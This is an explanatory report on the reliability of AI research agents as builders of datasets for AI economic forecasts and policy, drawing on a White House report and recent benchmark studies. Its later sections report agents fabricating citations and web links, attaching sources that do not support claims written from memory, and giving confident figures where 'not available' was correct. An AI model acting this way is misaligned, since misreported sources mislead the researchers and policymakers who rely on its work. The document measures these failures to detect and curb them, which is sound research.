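# How Reliable Are AI Research Agents as Builders of Evidence for AI Policy?

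## AI forecasts and the data they rest on

An AI forecast estimates what artificial intelligence will be able to do by some future date, or how it will affect an economy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) presents several kinds. In a 2023 survey, computer scientists gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every cognitive and physical task by 2047. On the prediction website Metaculus, the median date for the first "general AI system" moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Other forecasters extend a measured trend forward, and economists build models that convert assumptions about automation into a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

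People act on AI forecasts. Open Philanthropy did the research in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* to learn how soon AI might push the growth of world output to 20–30% a year, which would help it choose between causes to fund. Governments cite forecasts when they argue for tax rules, building permits and power stations.

For most of the history of forecasting, scholars and their assistants collected the data that forecasts rest on. They can now hand much of this work to a research agent, an AI system that decides what to search for, reads the sources it finds and records answers. How far to trust the result depends partly on the agent and partly on how the forecast uses the data.

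### Three kinds of data

Forecasts of very fast growth rely on long-run series of population and output. According to the essay *Could AI accelerate economic growth*, the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year in the distant past, by about 1% around 1800 and by about 3% in recent decades. For most of that period nobody was collecting these statistics, so the early values come from reconstructed series, which historians estimated later from partial records.

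A second group of figures covers AI itself, including computing power, revenue, investment, adoption and test performance. These series span few years and rise quickly. The computing power used to train a leading model, for example, has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Companies publish only some of the underlying facts.

Forecasts of AI's effect on ordinary work use ratings of tasks and occupations. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) wrote a rubric for judging whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for a task. Human annotators and GPT-4 each applied it to a US database of 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. GPT-4 is a language model from OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked. By these ratings, a language model alone would significantly speed up about 15% of US tasks, and the share rises to between 47 and 56% when software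 built on language models is included.

A rating is still a long way from a growth forecast. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, supplied the bridge: the gain in output depends on the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on each. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, breaks this into four factors:

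long-run productivity gain = share of GDP exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of income from those tasks

Arnon puts the first factor at 40%, the second at 23%, and the third at 25%, which later rises to 40%. The adoption rate, a fourth factor, spreads the gain over time. Arnon bases its shape on how personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing were adopted.

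Acemoglu used the same task ratings but got 20% for the first factor, half of Arnon's figure. By Arnon's account, the results differ because the two economists converted the rating categories into numbers differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks by how much of the work AI could do (none, less than half, 50–90%, 90–99%, or all) and, for convenience, scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu took the score of 0.5 to mean that AI can do 50% of a task and counted only tasks above 50% as exposed, which excluded the whole 50–90% category. Arnon included that category at 70% and weighted the 90–99% category at 95%, where Acemoglu used its score of 0.75. Because the factors are multiplied, Arnon's figure gives about 9% of GDP open to automation (40% × 23%), while Acemoglu's gives less than 5% (20% × 23%).

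### From data to policy in a White House report

All three kinds of data are relevant to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which the White House published in January 2026. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled ahead of the rest. The Council asks whether AI could cause another such divergence, finds that the United States leads on most measures, and presents the administration's policies as the way to stay ahead.

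In a table of nine forecasts, Acemoglu's is at the bottom, with a gain of 0.9 to 1.6% of US GDP over ten years, and Arnon's 1.5% is next to it. The two forecasts share the task ratings and most of the equation, so they don't independently confirm each other. Arnon assumes twice as much exposure as Acemoglu but spreads adoption over decades, so the forecast gain rises to 3.7% by 2075.

The highest figure, 45% or more, goes back to 2001, when Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out how fast output would grow once machines could substitute for human labour. In Hanson's simplest model the growth rate is

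g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), h is human population growth (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35% a year, a halving every two years). The other letters are the weights of human labour (α = 0.25), computers (γ = 0.02) and all other capital (β = 0.5) in production. These values give 4.3% a year. When machines can replace workers, labour's weight moves over to computers, so α falls to 0 and γ rises to 0.27, and the same formula gives 45%.

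All of Hanson's inputs are assumptions, though the values were meant to be conservative. Hanson uses history only as support, citing an earlier projection based on the record of world economic growth. The median projection was that the economy would switch to doubling every one to two years around 2025. Hanson attached large uncertainty to that date, and the switch had not happened by the end of 2025.

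The 45% is also a yearly growth rate, while the other rows in the table give a change in the level of GDP. The Council acknowledges this in a note, but its summary sentence combines both measures in one range, from "1 percent up to more than 45 percent".

The Council estimates that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and likens this to the railroad boom. Its staff could not find the matching railroad statistic, so they used railroad investment as a share of GDP, which was 0.2% in 1830, 0.9% in 1839 and 2.6% at its peak in 1854. An addition to GDP and a share of GDP are different measures, and American GDP in 1830 is itself a reconstruction. The Council's footnotes also date the railroad paper to 2014 in one place and 2024 in another. The Council suggests that the 1.3% seems to rule out the lowest forecasts, but this does not follow, because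 those forecasts start from the savings that come from using AI, while the 1.3% is money spent on building it.

The Council supports its claim of American leadership with the figure that the United States has "about 74 percent of the world's compute capacity for AI". The figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiles a dataset of about 500 large AI computing systems and estimates that it covers 10–20% of the world total. The Council repeats the coverage estimate in a note under its chart. If coverage is 20%, the American machines in the dataset make up about 15% of world capacity. The 80% of world capacity outside the dataset could be all American or not American at all, so the count alone is compatible with a true American share anywhere from 15% to 95%. Pilz and colleagues believe that their sample is broadly representative, and they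 may well be right, but extending the 74% share from the dataset to the world depends on that belief.

The Council then recommends immediate tax write-offs for data-centre equipment, faster permits, fewer state-level barriers and more electricity. It does not derive any of these from a particular row of the table. The forecasts show that a great deal is at stake, and the investment and computing figures show who is ahead. Some of that ranking is very secure. The United States had $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against $9 billion for China, so it would still come first if either figure were badly off. The policy recommendations are less secure, because people with different aims draw different lessons from similar data. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, also cite the trend in which the tasks AI can complete double in length or difficulty every seven months, but they argue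 for caps on resource use and for treating AI as a commons.

### Entries, codebooks and provenance

The $109 billion is an entry, which is one value in a dataset, here for one country in one year. Elsewhere in the same report, the Council puts US private AI investment in 2024 at $94 billion. To resolve such a conflict, a reader needs the codebook, which defines each variable and the rules for turning a source into a value. The reader also needs the provenance, which is the record of where an entry came from, down to the page or table.

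The charts' sources largely explain the difference between the two figures. Both figures come from the data company Quid, but the chart with the lower one also lists the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the consumer price index. The higher figure exceeds the lower by 16%, about as much as American prices rose between 2021 and 2024. The two figures are very likely the same amount expressed in different years' dollars. The Council labels both charts "Billions (USD)", without specifying a year.

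AI adoption rates can vary widely depending on how adoption is defined. The Council reports that about 10% of US firms use AI to produce goods and services, that 45% of businesses pay for an AI subscription, and that 78% of organizations use AI. It lists all three figures under business usage. A forecaster who needs an adoption rate could pick any of them, and without a codebook, people using the forecast wouldn't know which.

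### How much of the work the AI does

Afonso, Galiani and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research on a Loop*, distinguish three levels of AI involvement in building a dataset. The levels differ in who exercises judgement. At the lowest level, people supply the documents and a language model labels them. At the middle level, people design a pipeline that fixes what the software reads and in what order, and the model carries out particular steps, such as extracting a number from a page. At the highest level, a research agent receives a codebook and a unit to investigate, such as a country, then finds the sources itself and decides which to trust when they disagree.

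Three kinds of error matter most for what follows. A fabricated source is a cited document, quotation or figure that does not exist. Selection bias is distortion that arises when the sources or cases a researcher finds differ systematically from those they miss. False precision is stating a figure more exactly, or with a narrower range, than the evidence allows.

Datasets built by people have all three problems. People fabricated data and citations long before language models existed. Pilz and colleagues miss machines that companies don't disclose, as would anyone relying on public information. "About 74 percent" is a precise figure for a sample that covers only a tenth to a fifth of the total.

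Afonso and colleagues point out that a human research assistant may resolve an ambiguity or bend a coding rule to fit an odd case without recording the decision. An agent's search log at least records what it looked for. But *AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2025) warns that agents invent citations and statistics while sounding supremely confident, and advises economists to vet an agent's results as a professor vets the work of a team of assistants. It is therefore fairer to compare an agent with the human researchers who would otherwise do the job, including their cost and speed, than with a perfect researcher.

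### What agents already do, and what they could do

Language models have already helped produce some of the data behind the White House figures. GPT-4 worked at the lowest level, labelling, as one of the raters in the project by Eloundou and colleagues. Acemoglu's and Arnon's forecasts both rely on that project's ratings.

The computing dataset is a documented case of the middle level. Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches over successive 12-day windows from 2019 to 2025 and found more than 20,000 websites. They had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, list every AI supercomputer on each page with its chip count. Removing duplicates left roughly 2,500 candidates, and they used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find more sources on each. People then checked the candidates by hand before adding them, and a staff member of the research group Epoch AI checked more than 500 important entries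 again. The Perplexity step comes closest to an agent finding its own sources, but people chose the question and made the final decisions.

The chain behind the White House report has no other documented use of agents, though researchers may be using them without reporting it. The public examples of more ambitious work are newer than the report and concern other subjects. Afonso and colleagues had an agent find its own sources on tax expenditures in eight countries. *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) used GPT to assemble a dataset of 37,000 technologies and found that the lag from invention to adoption has shrunk from about 50 years to about 5 over the industrial age. A forecaster could easily use that result where Arnon uses the history of the personal computer. The paper also found GPT generally indistinguishable from human evaluators on more than 1,000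 human-annotated tasks, but those tasks tested classifying and rating, not finding the right sources.

In August 2025, Korinek described agents that download datasets, clean them, run the statistics and write up the result. Afonso and colleagues set three conditions under which the highest level should work: the information must be public, a codebook must be able to define the variables, and there must be a closed list of units to investigate. A country-by-country table of AI laws would meet these conditions, but a census of the world's AI supercomputers fits less well because nobody has a complete list of them to start from.

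## How agents build a dataset and how accurate it is

Afonso and colleagues propose a method called Deep Research on a Loop, in which an AI system repeats the same questions for every country under the same written rules. They argue that simply asking the system about each country in turn works badly. For local governments' borrowing rules in 30 countries over 20 years, it would produce 600 separate memos. One memo might be based on a constitution and the next on a statute, so the answers would not be comparable. Somebody would still have to turn the prose into data, and the only way to check a memo would be to repeat the research.

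### The steps

The researcher first describes the aim in ordinary language. A design agent then writes the codebook, which gives an exact question and a set of permitted answers for each variable. For example, a question about whether local governments can set their own taxes could have the answers "full", "limited" and "none".

The design agent also lists the units to investigate, such as each of 30 countries in each of 20 years, and ranks the acceptable sources. For legal questions, it might rank constitutions first, then statutes and regulations, and academic summaries last. When sources disagree, further rules might require the agent to prefer the more authoritative or more recent source, report both values, or ask a person.

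Every answer needs provenance, which consists of a word-for-word quotation, a link with an access date (or a document name and page), and a locator such as a paragraph number or table row. If the agent finds nothing, it must write a gap record listing what it searched for and why the search failed. In an ordinary spreadsheet, you can't tell from an empty cell whether a research assistant found nothing or nobody looked.

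Before the research starts, the researcher freezes the protocol, which fixes the codebook, the list of units, the source rules and the model version. A second agent then works through the units one by one. It may not add variables or reinterpret a rule, so the last country gets the same treatment as the first. If a rule turns out to be bad, the researcher issues a new version, runs the agent again and keeps the old entries on file. In a separate verification stage, another agent re-reads each cited source and judges whether it supports the entry.

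A well-run team of human assistants would use most of these devices too. According to Afonso and colleagues, the main difference is that an agent cannot fall back on common sense, as a person does, when the codebook doesn't cover a case. That may be too strong, since the agent in their own trial improvised sensibly at least once.

### A trial on tax breaks in eight countries

The trial updated the Global Tax Expenditures Database, which records the revenue that governments give up through tax exemptions, deductions and credits. The database's codebook for human coders consists of 18 loosely worded prompts. The design agent expanded these into 22 qualitative questions (such as whether a country publishes regular reports) with fixed categories, six numerical estimates and 12 fields about the evidence. The research agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, covered eight countries in Latin America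 and the Caribbean, out of 218 jurisdictions in the database.

The agent collected 129 sources, from 13 for Brazil to 21 for Argentina, and wrote 136 evidence records. The computing would have cost about $21 at list prices, or roughly 11 cents for each entry the agent filled in, but Afonso and colleagues paid a flat monthly subscription.

One entry is the revenue Argentina gives up through value-added tax (VAT) relief in 2025. The agent found a September 2025 report from Argentina's economy ministry. According to the agent's note, the row for all VAT relief had no amount in pesos, so the agent summed the amounts in two other rows.

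| | Million pesos | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| VAT relief in general tax rules | 10,632,064.4 | 1.23% |
| VAT relief in economic-promotion schemes | 1,311,227.6 | 0.15% |
| Total, as the agent entered it | 11,943,292.0 | 1.38% |

The sum is correct, and anyone with the report can check the reasoning because the record includes both the quotation and the note. But the total does not appear in the quotation, so a program that searched the quotation for it would not find it. The quotation also labels the larger row just "value-added tax", and a coder who took that row for the total would have entered a figure 11% lower. Afonso and colleagues call the addition a judgment call for the verification stage to settle, but they did not run that stage on any entry.

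The agent answered all 181 qualitative questions (22 per country, plus five extra ones for Barbados and Jamaica), but only 16 of the 48 numerical ones. Afonso and colleagues attribute the missing numbers to a codebook rule requiring, with few exceptions, that all estimates for a country come from the same report and year so that users could compare them. Reports in the region often give separate figures for VAT and income tax but combine smaller items. In such cases the agent, as a careful human coder might well have done, documented a gap instead of taking a figure from another report.

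The rule does not explain every gap, because the agent also recorded gaps for countries where it found no usable numerical source. Relaxing the rule would not fill those. Afonso and colleagues do not break down the 32 gaps by cause, so it is unclear how many the rule accounts for.

### Did the agent know the answers or was it too willing to give them?

The complete set of qualitative answers is harder to interpret than the gaps. An innocent explanation is that the questions were easy to answer. Afonso and colleagues chose this database partly because its questions are well defined. For example, every country either publishes regular reports or does not.

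The codebook allowed the agent to record a gap instead of choosing a category, but it never did so in 181 opportunities. An agent can easily pick a category on thin evidence. If it searches for a regular report and finds none, "no" looks like a finding, even though the report may be on a page the search missed.

Agents have trouble compiling lists that are both complete and free of wrong items. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 900 research questions, many of which ask for a complete list. The best agent got the answer exactly right 66% of the time. In another 10% of cases, it found every correct item but added wrong ones. Some agents stopped searching too early, and others padded their lists with guesses.

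*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models answer when they should not. Some of its questions ask for figures that companies do not publish, and only a justified "not available" earns full marks. On one of these, Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number from an anonymous blog. GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the same combination as in the tax trial, scored 34% on the group of questions that covers unavailable figures and conflicting sources. Its accuracy in the tax trial may have been much higher, because the benchmark used difficult financial questions and different search tools. The score is still a good reason not to assume that all 181 answers were well founded.

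The codebook required a quotation for every entry, but there are too few evidence records to show that every entry got its own. There are 136 records for 197 filled entries. Bolivia alone has 37 of the records, which leaves 99 for seven other countries with 159 qualitative answers between them. One record can support several entries, so the shortfall does not prove that any entry lacks evidence.

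The count of 181 answers therefore measures coverage. The accuracy of those answers will be unknown until someone runs the verification stage or compares them with the published database. Afonso and colleagues list both as next steps.

### Reading documents that people supply

An entry like Argentina's can be wrong because the agent chose the wrong report or because it misread the right one. Researchers have good measurements of misreading because they can give a model a page and compare its output with what is on the page.

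*Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (Griesshaber and Streb, 2025) describes a dataset of 306,070 German patents from 1877 to 1918. Griesshaber and Streb built it by using Google's Gemini 2.5 models to read 9,562 scanned pages, most of them in Gothic type. As a test, two student assistants transcribed 41 randomly chosen pages, one from each volume. The students skipped some patents that the model had transcribed, and Griesshaber and Streb at first suspected that the model had invented them. The students then corrected their work until nobody could find any more errors, and Griesshaber and Streb compared the model's output and the students' first transcription with this corrected version.

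| | Model | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Patents recovered, out of 1,385 | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| Correct fields within recovered patents | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| Correct patent numbers | 99.5% | 97.9% |
| Correct titles | 93.4% | 96.9% |

The students did better on titles largely because the model kept replacing an old form of the letter s, which the students had been told to reproduce, with the modern letter. This hardly matters for counting patents. The overall lead also depends on how accuracy is calculated. If every field of an unrecovered patent counts as wrong, the model got 94.6% of all fields right and the students 93.9%.

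The students and the model made different kinds of mistakes. The students skipped entries and swapped digits, writing 299187 for 299178. The model invented part of one patent's title and ended another entry with four words that are not on the page. German patent numbers run in sequence, so a skipped patent leaves a visible gap, but an invented title is harder to spot because it can look real.

The model processed all the pages within a day for about $1,200. At the students' pace of two hours per page, the job would have taken some 19,000 hours and cost at least €245,000. The accuracy figures may slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Griesshaber and Streb refined its instructions on the same 41 pages they used to score it.

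Bäcker-Peral, Meursault and Severen (2025), in *Can LLMs Credibly Transform the Creation of Panel Data from Diverse Historical Tables?*, avoided that problem. They used an LLM to extract county-level vehicle registrations from US state reports, whose layouts vary widely. They developed their instructions on 79 tables and kept 285 others for the test. For example, when they saw the model putting numbers into empty cells, they added an instruction to leave those cells empty. In the June 2026 version of the paper, the model's value is exactly right for 95.4% of cells and wrong for 3.3%, and the model returned no value for the rest. Most of the wrong values are close, and 99.4% of all the values it returned are within 10% of the truth. The model cost 11 cents per page, against $6 to $8 for an outsourcing firm.

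Afonso and colleagues credit this study with a higher figure, "98.6% fidelity". A summary by the Philadelphia Fed, the regional central bank where two of the study's three authors work, describes the 98.6% in an earlier version as an R-squared, which is the share of the variation in the true values that the model's values account for, rather than the share of entries that are correct. R-squared can be high even when many entries are slightly wrong, as long as large counties get large numbers and small counties get small ones. By coincidence, 98.6% also appears in the 2026 version, as the share of cells for which the model returned any value, correct or not.

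A dataset with high average accuracy can also contain a serious local failure. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues ran eight statistical analyses twice, once with the model's data and once with hand-checked data. The direction of the effect matched in all eight. The two estimates were statistically indistinguishable in six analyses, and in a seventh they differed by less than 3%. The eighth measured how strongly a county's vehicle ownership around 1920 predicted its ownership around 1930. The estimate was 0.26 with the model's data and 0.44 with the hand-checked data. Most of the difference came from one warped scan of Texas counties, on which the model assigned numbers to the wrong counties. An earlier version of their system, with older models, had read that page correctly.

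Neither project used a research agent. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues chose fixed steps instead because they could test each one separately against known answers. An agent that chooses its own steps can take many different routes, and someone would have to check them all.

### Finding the documents

Fixed steps are useful only once the documents have been gathered, and finding documents is much harder than reading them. In 2025 people were still much better than agents at finding them. Afonso and colleagues cite a test by Liu and Quan with 360 tasks that required finding economic figures on 82 authoritative websites. The best agent solved 46.9% of the tasks, and human experts solved 93.3%.

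*Sodium* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that much of an agent's performance depends on the software around the model. The paper tested agents on 105 data-gathering tasks from published research, such as compiling Italian household statistics for 1998 to 2016. Each agent received the row names, the columns and the website that held the data. All the agents ran on GPT-5, but the best of six existing agents filled in an average of 46.5% of each table correctly, while the paper's own agent reached 91.1%.

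Existing agents largely treated each entry as a separate search. Hu and colleagues' agent keeps a record of where it found earlier entries, so after finding the value for 1998, it can go straight to a similar page for 1999. It filled 72% of all entries directly from sources it had already found.

The 91.1% is less impressive because Hu and colleagues designed both the agent and the test, and because the scoring is lenient. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each entry meant the same as the true value, so "1%" could count as a match for "0.01". When Hu and colleagues required an exact match, their agent's score fell to 69.5%. The lenient score fairly measures whether the agent found the right fact, but a column that records some percentages as 1 and others as 0.01 contains hundredfold errors until someone cleans it.

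Each question in *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) names a complete set and asks for details of every member, without telling the agent which website to use or giving it the list of rows. One question asks who was elected head of each Korean metropolitan province in two successive local elections, along with the winner's party, age and vote share and the turnout. The agent has to work out that the table needs 34 rows and find the winners' ages somewhere other than the page with the election results.

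Jeong tested 20 models on 228 such tables. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8 out of 100 for finding the items, 74.3 for individual cells and 53.7 for complete rows. These are F1 scores, which fall when an agent misses correct answers or adds wrong ones. Only 19.3% of GPT-5.5's tables were entirely correct.

Agents usually identified the right rows for the table but filled some of them in wrongly. Tables with more rows were no harder, and more searching did not help. Qwen3.6 used 66 tool calls per table, twice as many as GPT-5.5, and scored only 16 for complete rows. Formatting explains few of the errors, because Jeong's scoring program already treats "12,742 km" and "12742" as equal. When Jeong had a language model accept other differences in wording, the row scores of the nine models in that comparison rose by five points at most. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since agents compiled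 it and a person checked only a sample.

Most of Xie and colleagues' questions require calculation as well as searching. GPT-5.5 scored highest of nine models, at 33.4% including partial credit. Two people classified 500 failed answers and attributed only 12–14% of them to not finding the source. The strongest models more often found the right numbers but combined them incorrectly.

For example, one question asks for the gross profit per vehicle of the Chinese carmaker BYD. The answer is the car division's revenue (602 billion yuan) times its gross margin (20.2%), divided by the number of cars delivered (4.27 million), which comes to about 28,500 yuan. GPT-5.5 found all three numbers but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan. That mistake should have made the answer 29% too high. Xie and colleagues report that it was 34% too low, so their account of the example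 must contain an error.

They conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck, but their scores only partly support this. GPT-5.5 scored just 38% on questions whose answer appears directly in a primary document. The BYD example does show that an agent can find the inputs and still produce an incorrect entry. Researchers can avoid some of these errors with a codebook that has the agent record only printed figures and leaves the arithmetic to ordinary software.

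Giving agents less help probably reduces their accuracy, but the drop from 91% to 74% to 33% is weak evidence of how much, because the three tests also used different models, subjects and scoring rules.

### Why rows fail more often than entries

Part of the gap between correct cells and correct rows is simple arithmetic. A row is correct only if every entry in it is correct. If each entry is right with probability p, and errors are independent of each other, the probability that a row of n entries is right is

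pⁿ

If a dataset has seven columns and each entry has a 92% chance of being right, independently of the others, about 56% of rows would be entirely correct (0.92⁷ ≈ 0.56). The other 44% would contain at least one mistake. For 90% of rows to be entirely correct, each entry would have to be right 98.5% of the time.

The results from Hu and colleagues and from Jeong allow a rough check of the formula. The first two lines below are for Hu and colleagues' tables, which average 4.7 entries per row, and the third is for Jeong's, which average 3.4.

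| | Correct entries | Correct rows, by the formula | Correct rows, measured | Correct tables, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing agent (GPT-5) | 46% | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| Hu and colleagues' own agent (GPT-5) | 92% | 67% | 76% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 on the Korean tables | 74% | 36% | 54% | 19% |

In each case more rows are correct than the formula predicts. Rows vary in length, which explains some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that errors cluster. An agent that opens the wrong page or misunderstands a table can get many entries wrong at once and leave the other rows correct, much as the model did with the Texas scan. Clustering leaves more rows fully correct, but it can make a column's average less accurate, because errors with a common cause may all be in the same direction and so not cancel out.

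The row figure matters to a researcher who multiplies several columns together for each country, because the whole row needs to be right. It matters less to a researcher who needs only the average of one column, because mistakes in the other columns don't affect it.

The newest models in Jeong's test were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Later models may well do better, since scores were rising quickly from one release to the next. GPT-5.4 scored 61.5 for individual cells and 41.6 for complete rows, and GPT-5.5 scored about 12 points higher on both. The score for finding the items rose by only four points, from 89.0, so most of the progress was in filling in the cells.

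## Fabricated sources and unsupported entries

The tests described so far compared agents' entries with correct answers. People who use a new dataset don't have those answers, so they have to judge an entry by whether its source exists, what the source contains and where the source's author got the information.

### Four ways a source can fail

South Africa's draft national AI policy of April 2026 cited academic journals that do not exist. Fabricated sources like these are the easiest failure to catch, because a person or a program can search for the journals and find nothing.

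An unsupported entry cites a real source that does not contain the claim attributed to it. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026), a paper on how AI systems mention brands, credits a researcher named Abbonato with the finding that 3–13% of links written by language models are invented. That range is the main result of another study, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), which cites a paper by Abbonato, so the two were probably mixed up. Checking that Abbonato's paper exists would not expose the mistake, so someone would have to read it.

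Even someone who reads the source may miss an error if the quotation is genuine but the agent misread the number. The abstract of *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) states that the accuracy of agents' citations "drops by approximately 42% on average" when the agents search more. The paper's tables show a drop of 42 percentage points, from an average of 79% to 37%, so accuracy fell by more than half. An agent that recorded a 42% fall would be wrong but could still support the entry with a word-for-word quotation. A program could catch a miscopied digit by comparing the entry with the quotation, but catching a wrong unit, year or definition usually takes a person who understands the subject.

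The hardest failure to catch occurs when a source contains the number, but its author copied it from an unsourced or machine-written page. The figure that Qwen 3.6 Plus took from an anonymous blog, in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, may be an example. The entry and the quotation both match the page, so a checker has to find out where the author got the number, which may be impossible.

Academic papers can pass on invented material too. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in the *Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The study covered about 125.6 million references, so about one in 31,000 was fabricated, but the rate rose between 2023 and 2026. A second study estimated that about 147,000 invented citations appeared in 2025 across four collections of papers. The *Lancet* study does not prove that AI wrote every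 fabricated citation it found, because companies that sell fake research papers or authors who cheat deliberately could also be responsible.

*Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* reports that Google Scholar creates records for documents that do not exist, so once a paper cites an invented source, a quick search for its title may return a result. However, models do not seem to repeat these inventions much from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that when a model fabricated a reference, it generally made up a new one.

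### How an agent with web access can still cite a false source

A language model can write a reference from memory. The 26 models in the biomedical study had no web search, and 55.4% of the references they gave were fabricated. The rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4% across models, and was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it declined to answer about half the time.

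A model with web search can copy links from its search results, but nothing forces it to. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that 613 people had with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Up to about 5% of the links the services cited had not appeared in their search results. At least 15% of the claims in their answers had no support in any page the search had returned, and probably came from the models' memory.

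An agent can also write a claim from memory and then attach a page that looks relevant. The page may happen to support the claim, but the agent did not get the claim from it. Rao and colleagues cite research by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of the citations from search-assisted models were of this kind.

An agent may also build a web address from parts of others. For example, if the addresses of a ministry's 2023 and 2024 reports end in the year, the agent might guess an address for a 2025 report that the ministry never published. Rao and colleagues suggest that agents combine addresses in a similar way, but they could not test this because the companies do not reveal how their systems work. Their one clue is that four OpenAI models with web search produced a total of about 110 dead links, and an internet archive had no copy of any of those pages. If the models had taken the links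 from real but outdated search results, the archive should have had at least a few of the pages.

Agents can also lose the origin of a record when they merge files. In *Self Driving Datasets*, Jones, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI research systems to build biomedical datasets from PubMed, an index of medical papers. Most downloaded existing databases and reshaped or combined them. Two of these, Claude's research mode and Kosmos, made tables of which molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. Both dropped the PubMed numbers for the source papers while removing duplicate rows. Each row still named its source database, so Jones and colleagues could restore a number for at least 39% of Claude's rows and 88% of Kosmos's. The restored numbers lead to a source for the whole database, not to the experiment behind the row.

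Another of Claude's tables, on how much of a swallowed drug reaches the bloodstream, had a PubMed number in each of its 4,525 rows, but only four different numbers in total. They identified papers about the collections that the agent had downloaded, not the papers that reported the measurements. The values may all be correct, but a user who wanted to check one would have to trace it back through the collection.

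Databases compiled by hand also contain errors. Jones and colleagues compared four of them with records from their own agent, Starling, which keeps the supporting passage with every record. They looked at molecules for which Starling had at least three records, and read the passages wherever Starling and a database disagreed. The databases were wrong for 5.5% to 19.7% of the molecules, and Starling was wrong for at most 1.8%. Jones and colleagues were evaluating their own agent, and they did not check cases where it agreed with a database, so they would have missed any shared errors. Still, they could settle most of the disagreements only because Starling had kept the passages. Starling does not check whether a paper's claims are correct, so it offers no protection against a paper that copied a bad number.

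### How often agents invent links

Rao and colleagues published the most detailed measurements in April 2026. Their program requested every web address a system cited. If an address returned an error or did not connect, the program looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. The researchers classified a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not.

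They applied this test to ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports. The others were language models with ordinary web search.

| System | Links tested | Dead | Likely invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
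| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than ordinary models do (10.7% of links against 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research links, so the 10.7% mostly reflects Gemini's rate. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than six of the eight ordinary models did.

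The study's results by academic field cover only dead links, not invented ones. They are based on 168,021 links that three newer models produced in answer to experts' questions. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, with economics at 6.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. Rao and colleagues took these links from the records of the models' search tools, so the differences between fields may reflect out-of-date search results more than invention.

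Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links lower bounds, partly because they did not count links they could not test, such as those to the many publishers' websites that refuse automated requests. When they opened a sample of the refused links in a browser, almost none led to an error page, but 84% led to a paywall or some other barrier that could hide an invented article address.

Other errors push the rates up. The Wayback Machine has copies of only part of the web, so a real page that disappeared before anyone saved it counts as invented, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Nobody knows which errors are larger, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

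Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that runs a similar test, so that the models could check and replace their own links. On 435 questions, they report, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's table of results doesn't quite match the text. For GPT-5.1, the table lists 0.6% of links as stale and another 1.8% as likely invented, for a total of 2.4%. That would be a sevenfold reduction, while the text reports a 26-fold one. The table may include links that the model proposed and later dropped.

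Either way the improvement is large, although the tool could not classify 10–20% of the links. The improvement also depends on the model. The smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

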